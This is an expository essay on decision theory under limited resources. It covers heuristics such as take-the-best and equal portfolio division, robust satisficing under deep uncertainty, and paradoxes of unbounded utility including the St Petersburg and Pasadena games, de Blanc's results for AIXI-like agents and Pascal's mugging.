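Halpern and colleagues compare their automata with the model that won a contest to predict how people choose between a safe option and a risky one. In that model, people sometimes explore, usually repeat their last choice, and otherwise rely on a small sample of what they have seen. The automata do all three. This general resemblance makes it plausible that such habits suit an agent with little memory, but it is weaker evidence than an accurate prediction would be.

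The main objection to all this work is that researchers can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour. In the first example, we can say that thinking costs someone more than 1.5 if she takes A without calculating, and less if she calculates. We could explain the students' higher standards for longer lists by supposing that they found each sum less tiring when there were more of them. The jurors' bias towards early evidence fits both a limit on memory and a cost of attention, so we can't tell from the bias which is correct. Halpern and his co-authors deliberately leave cost functions unspecified and call for work to find appropriate ones.

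The objection is much weaker if researchers estimate the costs in one task and use them to predict behaviour in another. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time when the options' utilities differ by 1, her *β* is 1. If *β* stays the same, she should pick the better option 88% of the time when the difference is 2. A different result would count against the model, unless its defenders add that people think harder when more is at stake. They would then have to say in advance how *β* changes with the stakes.

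## Simple rules where the world cannot be modelled

If thinking takes time and effort, an agent may do best with a simple method that is slightly less accurate than a complicated one. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) make the stronger claim that a heuristic, which is a rule that ignores some of the available information, can be more accurate than a method that uses all of it. They argue that this can happen even if gathering and processing information takes no time or effort. Resource rationality, by contrast, assumes that the agent's resources are limited.

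The effect arises when an agent must estimate how the world works from a limited record, instead of starting with the right probabilities for one of Savage's small worlds. It also depends on the environment. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer use the term ecological rationality for the study of how heuristics produce accurate decisions by exploiting the structure of particular environments.

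### How ignoring information can help

Suppose a café owner wants to predict how many customers will come next Saturday and Sunday. The true averages, which she doesn't know, are 104 on Saturdays and 96 on Sundays. Each day's number varies around its average with a variance of 400, so it typically differs from it by about 20. She has records for four weekends. She can average the Saturdays and Sundays separately, or average all eight days together.

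The expected squared error of her predictions has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true average and the method's average prediction across all the sets of records she might have had. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one set to another. Noise is the daily variation that no method can predict.

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
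|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | 0 | 400/4 = 100 | 400 | 500 |
| One average | 4² = 16 | 400/8 = 50 | 400 | 466 |

The single average predicts better even though it falsely assumes that both days are alike. Separate averages become better between 12 and 13 weekends of records, and at 16 weekends the totals are 425 for separate averages and 428.5 for the single one. If the true averages were 120 and 80, separate averages would be better from the first weekend.

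Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same pattern with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to samples of 30 days. Polynomials of higher degree fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on other days. In an artificial example where the true curve had degree 3, a degree-2 polynomial predicted better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the latter could match the true curve.

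The formula applies only to squared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bias and variance combine differently when an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the owner only wants to know which day is busier. With four weekends of records, separate averages give the right answer about 71% of the time if daily numbers follow a bell curve, while the single average can't give her an answer.

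### Deciding by one reason

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no facts, called cues, and has three rules.

1. Look through the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it distinguishes.
2. Stop at the first cue that is true of one city and not the other.
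3. Choose the city of which it is true.

Suppose that in 50 pairs only one city has a top-division football team, and that city is the larger one in 40 of them. The cue's validity is then 0.8. If no cue has a higher validity, and city A has a team while city B doesn't, take-the-best chooses A, even if B has an airport and a university and A has neither. Another heuristic, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each city, so it would choose B. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives the cues the weights that best fit the known cases, then adds up the weights.

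Keeney and Raiffa wrote that it is rarely reasonable to decide by the first difference in this way. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the idea in 1999, in 20 studies that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe. In one study, the task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Half of the datasets came from a textbook on regression. The researchers fitted each method to one half of the data and tested it on the other. Regression fitted the first half best but predicted the second half less accurately than either heuristic. Take-the-best was the most accurate, and it looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods looked up 7.7. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

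In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best on the city task with stronger methods than regression: a neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that match new cases to stored ones. Take-the-best equalled or beat them all when the methods trained on up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they trained on more. However, the test included the training cities, which favours methods that fit their training data too closely. In 2006, Brighton repeated the comparison but tested the methods only on unseen cities, and take-the-best was more accurate than its rivals at every sample size.

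Gigerenzer and Brighton think take-the-best succeeds because it ignores how the cues are related. A "greedy" version accounts for these relations by recalculating each cue's validity for the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. Schmitt and Martignon proved that this version fits known data better, but on unseen cities it did worse than take-the-best and about as well as the complex methods.

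Gigerenzer and Brighton also built two artificial environments in which they could measure bias and variance separately. Take-the-best beat the greedy version when every cue was as strongly correlated with the right answer as possible, and lost to it when the cues were unrelated to each other. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, so nearly all the difference came from variance. In some environments, take-the-best and a weighted sum always give the same answer. This happens, for example, when the right weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, because the later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one.

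Critics object that the figure of 2.4 cues per decision understates the work, because someone first has to estimate how valid each cue is and rank the cues. This objection weakens the claim that take-the-best saves effort. It doesn't affect the results on accuracy, because the cue order in those tests came from the same training data that the rival methods used.

### Dividing money equally

Harry Markowitz won the Nobel Prize in economics for a method of choosing investments to get the best balance between average return and risk. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, he divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds. Economists call this the 1/*N* rule, where *N* is the number of funds.

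DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, used seven datasets to compare the rule with 14 models, including Markowitz's and several extensions designed to reduce estimation error. They estimated each model's inputs from ten years of returns and used the model to choose a portfolio for the next month. They then moved the ten-year window forward a month and repeated this until the data ran out.

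None of the models was consistently better than equal division on any of three measures. These were the Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe asset, per unit of risk), the certainty-equivalent return (the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky one) and turnover (the amount of trading). Among the 15 strategies, equal division ranked first on certainty-equivalent return, second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

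Markowitz's method requires an average return and a variance for each asset, and a covariance for each pair. That is 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Ten years of data supplies only 120 monthly returns per asset. If an asset's monthly return typically varies by 5 percentage points, the estimate of its average after 120 months is still typically off by 5/√120, or about 0.46 points a month. If the true averages of two assets differ by 0.2 points, the method will often put more money in the worse one. Equal division requires no estimates, so it avoids this source of error.

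DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the optimising models would need to beat equal division. With figures matched to the US stock market, the models would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Gigerenzer's popular account, which Collins quotes in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, mentions only the 500 years. Both figures come from calculations and simulations, and would change if the market behaved differently.

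Many economists have since tried to build a better optimiser. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* argues for models that use limited information, such as each asset's volatility, and ignore the relations between assets. Take-the-best simplifies in a similar way by ignoring the relations between cues. Gelmini (2024) replicated the original study and found that making the portfolio more stable, or changing the estimation window or holding period, was not enough to beat equal division systematically.

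### A better optimiser, and the choice of rule

The café owner can also use part of the difference between Saturdays and Sundays, by starting from the overall average and moving a quarter of the way towards each day's own average. Her expected squared error is then about 462, lower than if she used the difference in full or ignored it. Ridge regression does something similar by shrinking the weights of cues towards zero, and Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge that it often beats unbiased methods. The bias–variance argument therefore supports some simplification, but it doesn't show that the best simplification is a heuristic.

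It doesn't refute expected utility theory either. Suppose that before seeing any records, the owner expects each day's average to differ from the overall one by about 4, in either direction. If she wants to minimise squared error, she maximises expected utility by moving about a quarter of the way. An agent who uses probabilities like this can't expect to do worse by looking at free information, a result known as Good's principle. Separate averages did badly because using them means treating rough estimates as exact, and a portfolio optimiser can fail for the same reason.

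A defender of heuristics can ask where the owner's initial expectation came from, since an agent who knows too little to model its world may also know too little to decide how much to simplify. If the true averages were 120 and 80, moving only a quarter of the way would raise her error to about 678, compared with 500 if she used separate averages.

But choosing a heuristic takes the same kind of knowledge. Twelve weekends is the right point for the owner to stop using a single average only because the two days differ by 8 customers, and that difference is what she is trying to find out. Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that researchers have some partial answers but are far from fully understanding how people select heuristics.

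Memory limits which rules a person can use. A spectator can use the rule "bet on the tennis player you have heard of" only if she has heard of just one of the two players. This rule predicted matches at Wimbledon in 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings did. A person can also change the stopping rule when a task is new. If she doesn't know which cues are best, she can keep looking up cues until two favour the same option, which works well if cues are easy to look up.

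An agent with enough records can also test several rules on cases it has set aside and keep the most accurate one. This works only if future cases resemble past ones. A government planning for the next century cannot use this method, because it has no comparable centuries on which to test its rules.

### Plans that remain acceptable

Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for decisions in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the possible futures. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes a rule called robust satisficing for such decisions. The agent first decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

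Suppose a coastal town must choose one of three sea walls. The table gives each wall's value in five scenarios, from the smallest rise in sea level to the largest. The town considers a value of at least 50 acceptable.

| Wall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Acceptable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 2 scenarios |
| Medium | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 4 scenarios |
| High | 30 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 65 | 3 scenarios |

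Robust satisficing selects the medium wall. If the town assigned the scenarios probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 as its best guess, the low wall would have the highest expected utility, at 82.5, against 67 for the medium wall and 38 for the high one. But choosing the low wall would rely heavily on a guess the town doesn't trust. A town that considered only the worst case would build the high wall, because its lowest value, 30, is higher than the lowest value of either other wall.

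Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making, which applies this idea to much larger problems. In a 2000 study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-saving technology. They built a simulated economy, found 1,611 plausible combinations of its unknown quantities, and varied the five quantities that mattered most. They measured each policy's regret in each scenario, meaning how far it fell short of the best policy for that scenario. They found that taxes with subsidies could do better than taxes alone if people had different preferences and could either learn about the technology by using it or gain increasing returns from it.

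### A separate norm or a tool

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing is a standard for correct choices or a procedure that helps people make them. Defending it as a procedure requires evidence that it works. Nobody has that evidence yet for policies whose effects will take centuries, so Mogensen and Thorstad think the appeal of robust satisficing must rest mainly on its plausibility as a standard.

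It is attractive as a norm because a plan that is best on one guess about the probabilities may be disastrous on others that fit the evidence equally well. But it is unclear how to count the cases in which a plan is acceptable. Counting the town's five scenarios equally gives the same ranking as assigning each a probability of 1/5, with a utility of 1 for acceptable results and 0 for the rest. The three walls then have expected utilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. If an analyst split the fifth scenario into three versions, the high wall would be acceptable in five scenarios out of seven and the medium wall in only four. The rule would therefore depend on probabilities, which it was meant to avoid.

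The town could instead choose the wall whose expected utility is acceptable on the largest share of the probability functions that fit the evidence. Savage objected to this too, on the grounds that an agent who gives equal weight to the right probability of a flood being 0.2 and its being 0.6 has a probability of 0.4 herself, and can maximise expected utility with that.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that, on some views, no single probability function is right, and the appropriate response to poor evidence is the whole set of functions. Weighting the functions is then different from assigning them probabilities. But they point out that advocates of robust satisficing often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that one of the functions is correct. The reply doesn't apply to a count of scenarios, because exactly one scenario will happen.

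They also ask why a robust plan should be good enough on most probability functions, instead of the best on most of them. They answer by comparing the functions to voters. Suppose 60% of the functions favour a tax with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone. If the analyst splits the first policy into versions with a large and a small subsidy, each may be the favourite of only 30%, and the tax alone would win. If each function can instead approve every policy that is good enough, splitting the first policy does not hurt its chances.

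This defence requires a fixed standard of "good enough". The regret measure that Robalino and Lempert used doesn't provide one, because adding an option can make an existing one unacceptable even though its results haven't changed. Mogensen and Thorstad add that an outcome can be catastrophic even if nothing could have prevented it. They concede that other voting methods, with no threshold, might do even better.

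They reach no firm verdict on whether robust satisficing is a sound norm. The case for treating it as a rival to expected utility is weakest when the rule counts scenarios, because the count behaves like a probability and the threshold discards information. For example, the low wall falls short of the threshold in both the third and fifth scenarios, but it is worth 40 in one and nothing in the other.

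The analysis behind it can also help someone who does maximise expected utility. If only the first and fourth scenarios were possible, the low wall would be better than the medium one whenever the fourth had a probability below 0.375. The town would only need to judge whether the probability was above or below that figure. Robalino and Lempert similarly used their simulations to map the probabilities at which each policy was better. They found that combining taxes with subsidies was preferable when serious climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely.

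## What goes wrong when utility has no upper bound

An agent that trusts its probabilities may still be unable to rank its options if its utility function is unbounded, meaning that it has no finite upper limit or no finite lower limit. A utility function can be unbounded whether or not the agent has limited time or memory. Every outcome still has a finite utility, but the problem arises when an option could lead to infinitely many different outcomes.

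### The St Petersburg game

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the problem in 1713. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the player gets a prize with a utility of 2^*n*.

The first heads comes on toss *n* with probability 1/2^*n*, so each possible result adds (1/2^*n*) × 2^*n* = 1 to the expected utility. If the game stops after *n* tosses and pays nothing for all tails, it is worth *n*. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than *n*. This holds for every *n*, so the full game is worth more than any finite amount. Yet it always pays a finite amount, and three times out of four it pays no more than 4.

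In 1728, the mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed that extra money matters less to people the more they have. Suppose the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and utility is the square root of the number of coins. The game is then worth only as much as a guaranteed payment of about 2.9 coins. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes make the expected utility infinite again. With the same utility function, a prize of 4^*n* coins has a utility of 2^*n*. If utility is unbounded, the prize for each toss can always be made large enough to produce this result.

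Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is lying, because no bank has unlimited funds. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that the problem remains if the agent gives the offer any positive probability of being genuine. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing a game that stops after a trillion tosses is worth 1,000, and the value rises without limit as the maximum number of tosses increases.

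### A game that no outcome can match

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) consider Lin, an agent who values every extra dollar equally. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their average payoff. A St Petersburg ticket that pays in dollars is therefore worth more to her than any finite sum.

Suppose Lin also owns something worth more to her than any finite sum, such as a priceless painting. She would not swap it for the ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum. So everything she could own is worth either less or more than the ticket.

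A bet that pays $1 if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin. No coin has that value, but we can imagine one that does. By contrast, no imaginable outcome is worth exactly as much as the ticket, even if we allow infinite utilities of any kind, because getting that outcome for certain would again be either better or worse than the ticket. A theory that gives every option a utility therefore can't represent Lin's preferences.

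That is awkward for theorists, but Lin can still rank the ticket above any sum of money. She runs into trouble herself when she learns something.

### A swap that ends in a sure loss

Suppose Lin has a ticket, A, for one St Petersburg game. A stranger in another city offers Lin $100 and ticket B, for a separate game with a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip costs $50.

1. The two games are alike, so before Lin knows either result, she prefers B plus a net $50 to A. She sets out.
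2. On the stranger's doorstep, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B pays $16.
3. Swapping would now give her $116. A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it.
4. She goes home with A, having spent $50. Whatever A pays, she would be $50 better off if she had never left.

B was certain to pay some finite sum, so Lin would have refused the swap whatever she learned. If she foresees this, she will stay at home. But Russell and Isaacs describe another offer that costs her money even if she looks ahead. This time the stranger will come to her, tell her what A pays, and then let her give up A and $100 in exchange for B. She knows she will accept, whatever A pays. But before she learns what A pays, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have met him, refused the swap and kept her $50.

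Lin could avoid both losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Russell and Isaacs say this strikes them as "giving up", because decision theory would then guide only her choice of plan. The rule that protected the graduate from the money pump settled only the choices that her preferences left open. On the doorstep, however, Lin prefers A to $116 and would have to make the swap anyway.

### The countable sure-thing principle

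Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this kind of reversal when a question has finitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with a countable infinity of answers, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each answer must have a positive probability. Their countable sure-thing principle has two parts:

- If one option is at least as good as another given each answer, it is at least as good overall.
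- If it is also strictly better given at least one answer, it is strictly better overall.

Lin prefers B given any result for A, and she prefers A given any result for B. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

Russell and Isaacs argue that some of the best reasons for accepting Savage's principle support theirs equally well. People who violate either principle can end up worse off for certain, just because they learned the answer to a question. This seems no more excusable when the question has infinitely many possible answers. Such questions are common, since even someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything she might see.

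People who violate either principle may also reject good advice. Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and values as Lin has seen B's result, but can only tell her what to do. He will advise her not to swap, whatever he saw. Before the trip, Lin would rather commit to swapping than follow his advice.

Some philosophers compare one person's choices at different times to moves by different players in a game. Each move can be rational even if the combined result is bad. Russell and Isaacs reply that this reasoning undermines the argument for Savage's principle just as much. Others point out that when there are infinitely many strategies, there may be a better alternative to every one of them, so an agent can't be blamed for choosing a bad one. But Lin had only a few strategies, and none was certain to turn out better than staying at home.

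A defender of unbounded utility could restrict the principle to options that aren't better than every one of their possible outcomes. That would permit Lin's preferences, but it wouldn't prevent her losses.

Russell and Isaacs say they aren't sure what to think. They discuss a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they lead to the same losses as Lin's unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a dollar.

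### A contradiction from preferences alone

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found a short proof that uses an agent's preferences between lotteries instead of utilities. Let *X*₀ be an ordinary outcome, and *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₄, *X*₈ and so on be better and better ones. We write ½*X*₀ + ½*X*₂ for an even chance of *X*₀ or *X*₂, and *A* < *B* when the agent prefers *B* to *A*. The proof makes three assumptions.

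1. Antisymmetry: the agent never has both *A* < *B* and *B* < *A*.
2. Unbounded utility: each outcome is more than twice as good as the last, relative to *X*₀. So *X*₁ < ½*X*₀ + ½*X*₂, *X*₂ < ½*X*₀ + ½*X*₄, and so on. Also, *X*₀ < ½*X*₀ + ½*X*₁.
3. Dominance: replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Now consider this lottery:

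*L* = ½*X*₀ + ¼*X*₁ + ⅛*X*₂ + (1/16)*X*₄ + …

By the second assumption, we can replace each outcome with a coin toss that the agent prefers. By dominance, the result is better than *L*:

*L* < ½(½*X*₀ + ½*X*₁) + ¼(½*X*₀ + ½*X*₂) + ⅛(½*X*₀ + ½*X*₄) + …

On the right-hand side, the total probability of *X*₀ is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. The probability of *X*₁ is ¼, that of *X*₂ is ⅛, and that of *X*₄ is 1/16. These are the probabilities in *L*, so the right-hand side is *L*. The agent therefore prefers *L* to *L*, which contradicts antisymmetry.

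The proof rearranges only probabilities, which are never negative and add up to 1, so their order doesn't affect the total, as it can in other infinite sums. The proof assumes that the agent has preferences over lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, but not that preferences are complete or transitive. Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility can therefore try to exclude some of those lotteries.

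The contradiction comes from an endless sequence of options, each at least twice as good as the last. Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy the infinite version of independence exactly when they satisfy the ordinary version and contain no such sequence in either direction. Infinite value alone doesn't cause the contradiction. In their example, Maggie can go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home. She prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain visit to the park, so the aquarium is infinitely better to her. She ranks lotteries by the chance of the aquarium and breaks ties by the chance of the park, and none of Lin's problems arise.

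### When outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad

Christiano's stronger results replace dominance with principles that are harder to reject. One applies to agents for whom outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose a coin game has the following payoffs, with later payoffs continuing the pattern.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
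| Utility | 1 | −2 | 7 | −14 | 31 |

We can divide this game into smaller lotteries in two ways.

- Pair toss 1 with toss 2, toss 3 with toss 4, and so on. Each pair is worth 0. For example, ½ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = 0, and ⅛ × 7 − (1/16) × 14 = 0.
- Leave toss 1 by itself, and pair toss 2 with toss 3, toss 4 with toss 5, and so on. Toss 1 pays 1. If the first heads comes on toss 2 or 3, the average payoff is (−¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 7)/(3/8) = 1. Every later pair is also worth 1.

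The problem comes from the principle that if every part of a lottery is at least as good as *X*, then so is the whole lottery, and likewise for "at most as good". By this principle, the game is at most as good as an outcome worth 0 on the first division, and at least as good as an outcome worth 1 on the second. If preferences are transitive, the outcome worth 0 is then at least as good as the outcome worth 1.

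To avoid this result, an agent would have to accept that a lottery can be worth less than 1 even if every part of it is worth at least 1. A principle about indifference fails too. If the agent is indifferent between *X* and each part of a lottery, it should surely be indifferent between *X* and the whole. But then this game would be exactly as good as both 0 and 1.

Another of Christiano's results involves only good outcomes. It assumes transitivity and a weaker form of dominance, with "at least as good" in place of "better". It also assumes that a chance of something better is worse than getting it for certain. An agent could drop this last assumption and treat all lotteries with infinite expected utility as equally good, but it would then be indifferent between getting a St Petersburg ticket for certain and having a 1% chance of one.

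### The Pasadena game

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek found a game with a different problem, which they introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004). In the Pasadena game, someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss *n*, the player wins 2^*n*/*n* when *n* is odd and loses 2^*n*/*n* when *n* is even. After multiplying by the probabilities, we get:

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

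Now take the same terms in another order, with two negative terms after each positive one:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − 1/6 − ⅛ + … = ½ − ¼ + 1/6 − ⅛ + … = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35

We can get any total by reordering the terms. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. To reach 100, for example, we add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it falls below 100, and so on. The terms shrink towards zero, so the total gets closer and closer to 100.

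The order in which we list the payoffs shouldn't affect what the game is worth. Nover and Hájek imagine that the organisers write each payoff on a card, drop the cards and stack them in a new order, which doesn't change the game.

*Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) replies that decision theory should be sensitive to order, and that the real problem is that it gives several conflicting verdicts on this game. The results need not come in the order of the tosses, because a single dart could decide the game instead. Half the board would stand for heads on toss 1, a quarter for heads on toss 2, and so on, and no result would come before any other.

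Kenny Easwaran suggested in 2008 that the game is worth ln 2. If a player fixes a large enough number of plays in advance, her average payoff is almost certain to be close to that figure, which he calls the game's weak expectation. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* objects that a weak expectation can be a very poor guide to the value of playing once. Paul Bartha has described a game that produces the same series of terms but has no weak expectation.

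The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every case, so it is clearly better. Neither game has an expected utility, so we can't show this by comparing expected utilities. The standard axioms don't help either, because Terrence Fine showed that they allow any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. Hájek and Nover (2008) point out in *Complex Expectations* that an agent could even satisfy the axioms while valuing the Pasadena game above the other two.

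Hájek and Smithson show how the problem spreads to ordinary decisions. Suppose someone is choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and thinks there is a tiny chance that each choice will lead to a Pasadena game. Neither meal then has an expected utility, so she can't use expected utility theory to choose between them.

### Weighing every computable environment

An agent that considers every computable environment, as AIXI does, can't simply give such games a probability of zero. Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that all of such an agent's untried actions have undefined expected utilities if the following conditions hold.

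- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations.
- There is a program that calculates a positive minimum for each environment's probability. For example, the minimum might depend only on the length of the environment's program.
- The agent's utilities are at least as large, ignoring plus and minus signs, as the values of some computable function that has no ceiling.

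The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers.

1. List all programs, and let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs outputs, ignoring those that never finish. For any computable function, *B*(*n*) is larger than that function's value for infinitely many *n*.
2. For each program that finishes, construct an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far. When the agent takes the action in question, the environment runs the program and produces an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in either direction, as the program's output.
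3. By the second condition, the largest amount by which we might have to multiply these environments' probabilities to reach 1 grows no faster than some computable function. So *B*(*n*) exceeds it infinitely often.
4. For infinitely many environments, probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't settle on a finite value.

De Blanc's later version, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), covers an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper bound, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined, and if it has no lower bound either, they are all undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption, because it is like caring about one's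 perceptions of family and friends instead of about the people themselves.

Critics of the 2007 theorem object to its second condition, which requires that the agent be able to calculate a minimum probability for every program on the list. The agent must do this without knowing whether the program describes an environment, or how much utility that environment would produce. Some programs never finish and so don't describe an environment, and no method can identify all of them. An agent could instead assign lower probabilities to environments that offer more utility. Its expected utilities might then be finite, but no program could calculate the minimum probabilities.

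This objection limits the theorem's scope but doesn't refute it. An agent can't combine a computable, unbounded utility function with a probability rule like Solomonoff's, but another rule might allow unbounded utility. De Blanc notes that an agent could also consider fewer environments, or have a utility function that no program can compute.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets AIXI pursue utility functions other than a sum of rewards. It requires these functions to be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. If the agent has only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, every continuous utility function on its histories is bounded, so de Blanc's problem doesn't arise.

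### Pascal's mugging

Very large finite numbers also cause trouble. In the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the size of a possible reward can grow much faster than the length of its description. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. One more arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. If the extra arrow makes a hypothesis 8 bits longer, Solomonoff's rule makes the hypothesis only 256 times less probable.

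The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet. Pascal values its contents at one happy day, and the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this. The offer is therefore worth 10^18/10^16 = 100 happy days on average, so he hands over his wallet.

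Unlike the St Petersburg game, this choice involves only finite expected utilities, and the theory gives a clear answer, but one that seems absurd. Being more sceptical would not have protected Pascal, because the mugger could have promised more. With unbounded utility, Pascal is safe only if the probability he assigns to the mugger keeping a promise falls fast enough as the promises grow.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for the fact that he may be wrong about his expected utilities, and they discuss how much this would help him avoid future muggings.

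In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub. He doesn't need to claim magical powers, because he argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

A tiny chance of a huge benefit can also be a reason not to pay. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1.1-in-10-quadrillion chance that refusing the original mugger will bring him the same 1,000 quadrillion days. Refusing is then worth 110 days, plus the one day that the money in his wallet is worth, compared with 100 days for paying. His decision depends on a probability difference of one in 100 quadrillion, which no bounded agent could estimate.

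## Repairs for unbounded utility and what each costs

If Pascal's utility has a ceiling, he can safely refuse the mugger. Let *u*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of happy days at stake. One day has a utility of 0.5 and 999 days have a utility of 0.999, but no number of days reaches 1. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance of anything the mugger could promise is therefore worth less than 10^−16. Pascal keeps his wallet because the day it would buy is worth 0.5.

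If utility has a ceiling and a floor, every gamble has an expected utility. If the prizes in the St Petersburg game stop growing at 2^20, the first 20 tosses each add 1 to the expected utility and all the later ones together add 1, for a total of 21. Christiano's contradiction also disappears, because outcomes can't keep doubling in value below a ceiling.

The drawback appears when the agent already has a lot. If it is sure of 1,000 days, its utility is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999001. A 99.9% chance of a larger number of days is worth less than 0.999, so the agent refuses it, however large the number. Changing the formula to *x*/(10^12 + *x*) makes utility rise almost in proportion to days for everyday amounts. The agent still refuses a 99.9% chance of any larger number, but only once it is sure of at least 999 trillion days.

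### Timid, reckless or intransitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that every way of valuing gambles has a drawback of this kind. They imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with probability less than 1 in 10^21, and she dies that night.

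Each swap looks like an improvement, but the whole series looks like a disaster. A theory can respond in three ways.

- A timid theory sometimes rejects a tiny drop in probability, however much the payoff grows.
- A reckless theory gives up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of some larger, finite one.
- An intransitive theory can rank B above A and C above B without ranking C above A.

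Every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, some larger payoff always makes up for the next small drop in probability. A finite chain of improvements then leads from a sure payoff to an arbitrarily small chance of a much larger one. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the end of the chain above the start, so it is reckless. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility function is unbounded, and timid exactly when it is bounded.

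### What a ceiling does to other choices

Timidity can lead an agent to refuse one of the devil's later offers, which may not seem so bad, since the agent already has a ticket for an enormous number of years. But it also affects choices between unlikely payoffs. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a machine has a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can redesign it to save 10,000, but in 1% of the cases where the original would have worked, the new design saves only 999. Each further redesign multiplies the larger number by 10 and subtracts one life from the smaller. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine has a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody.

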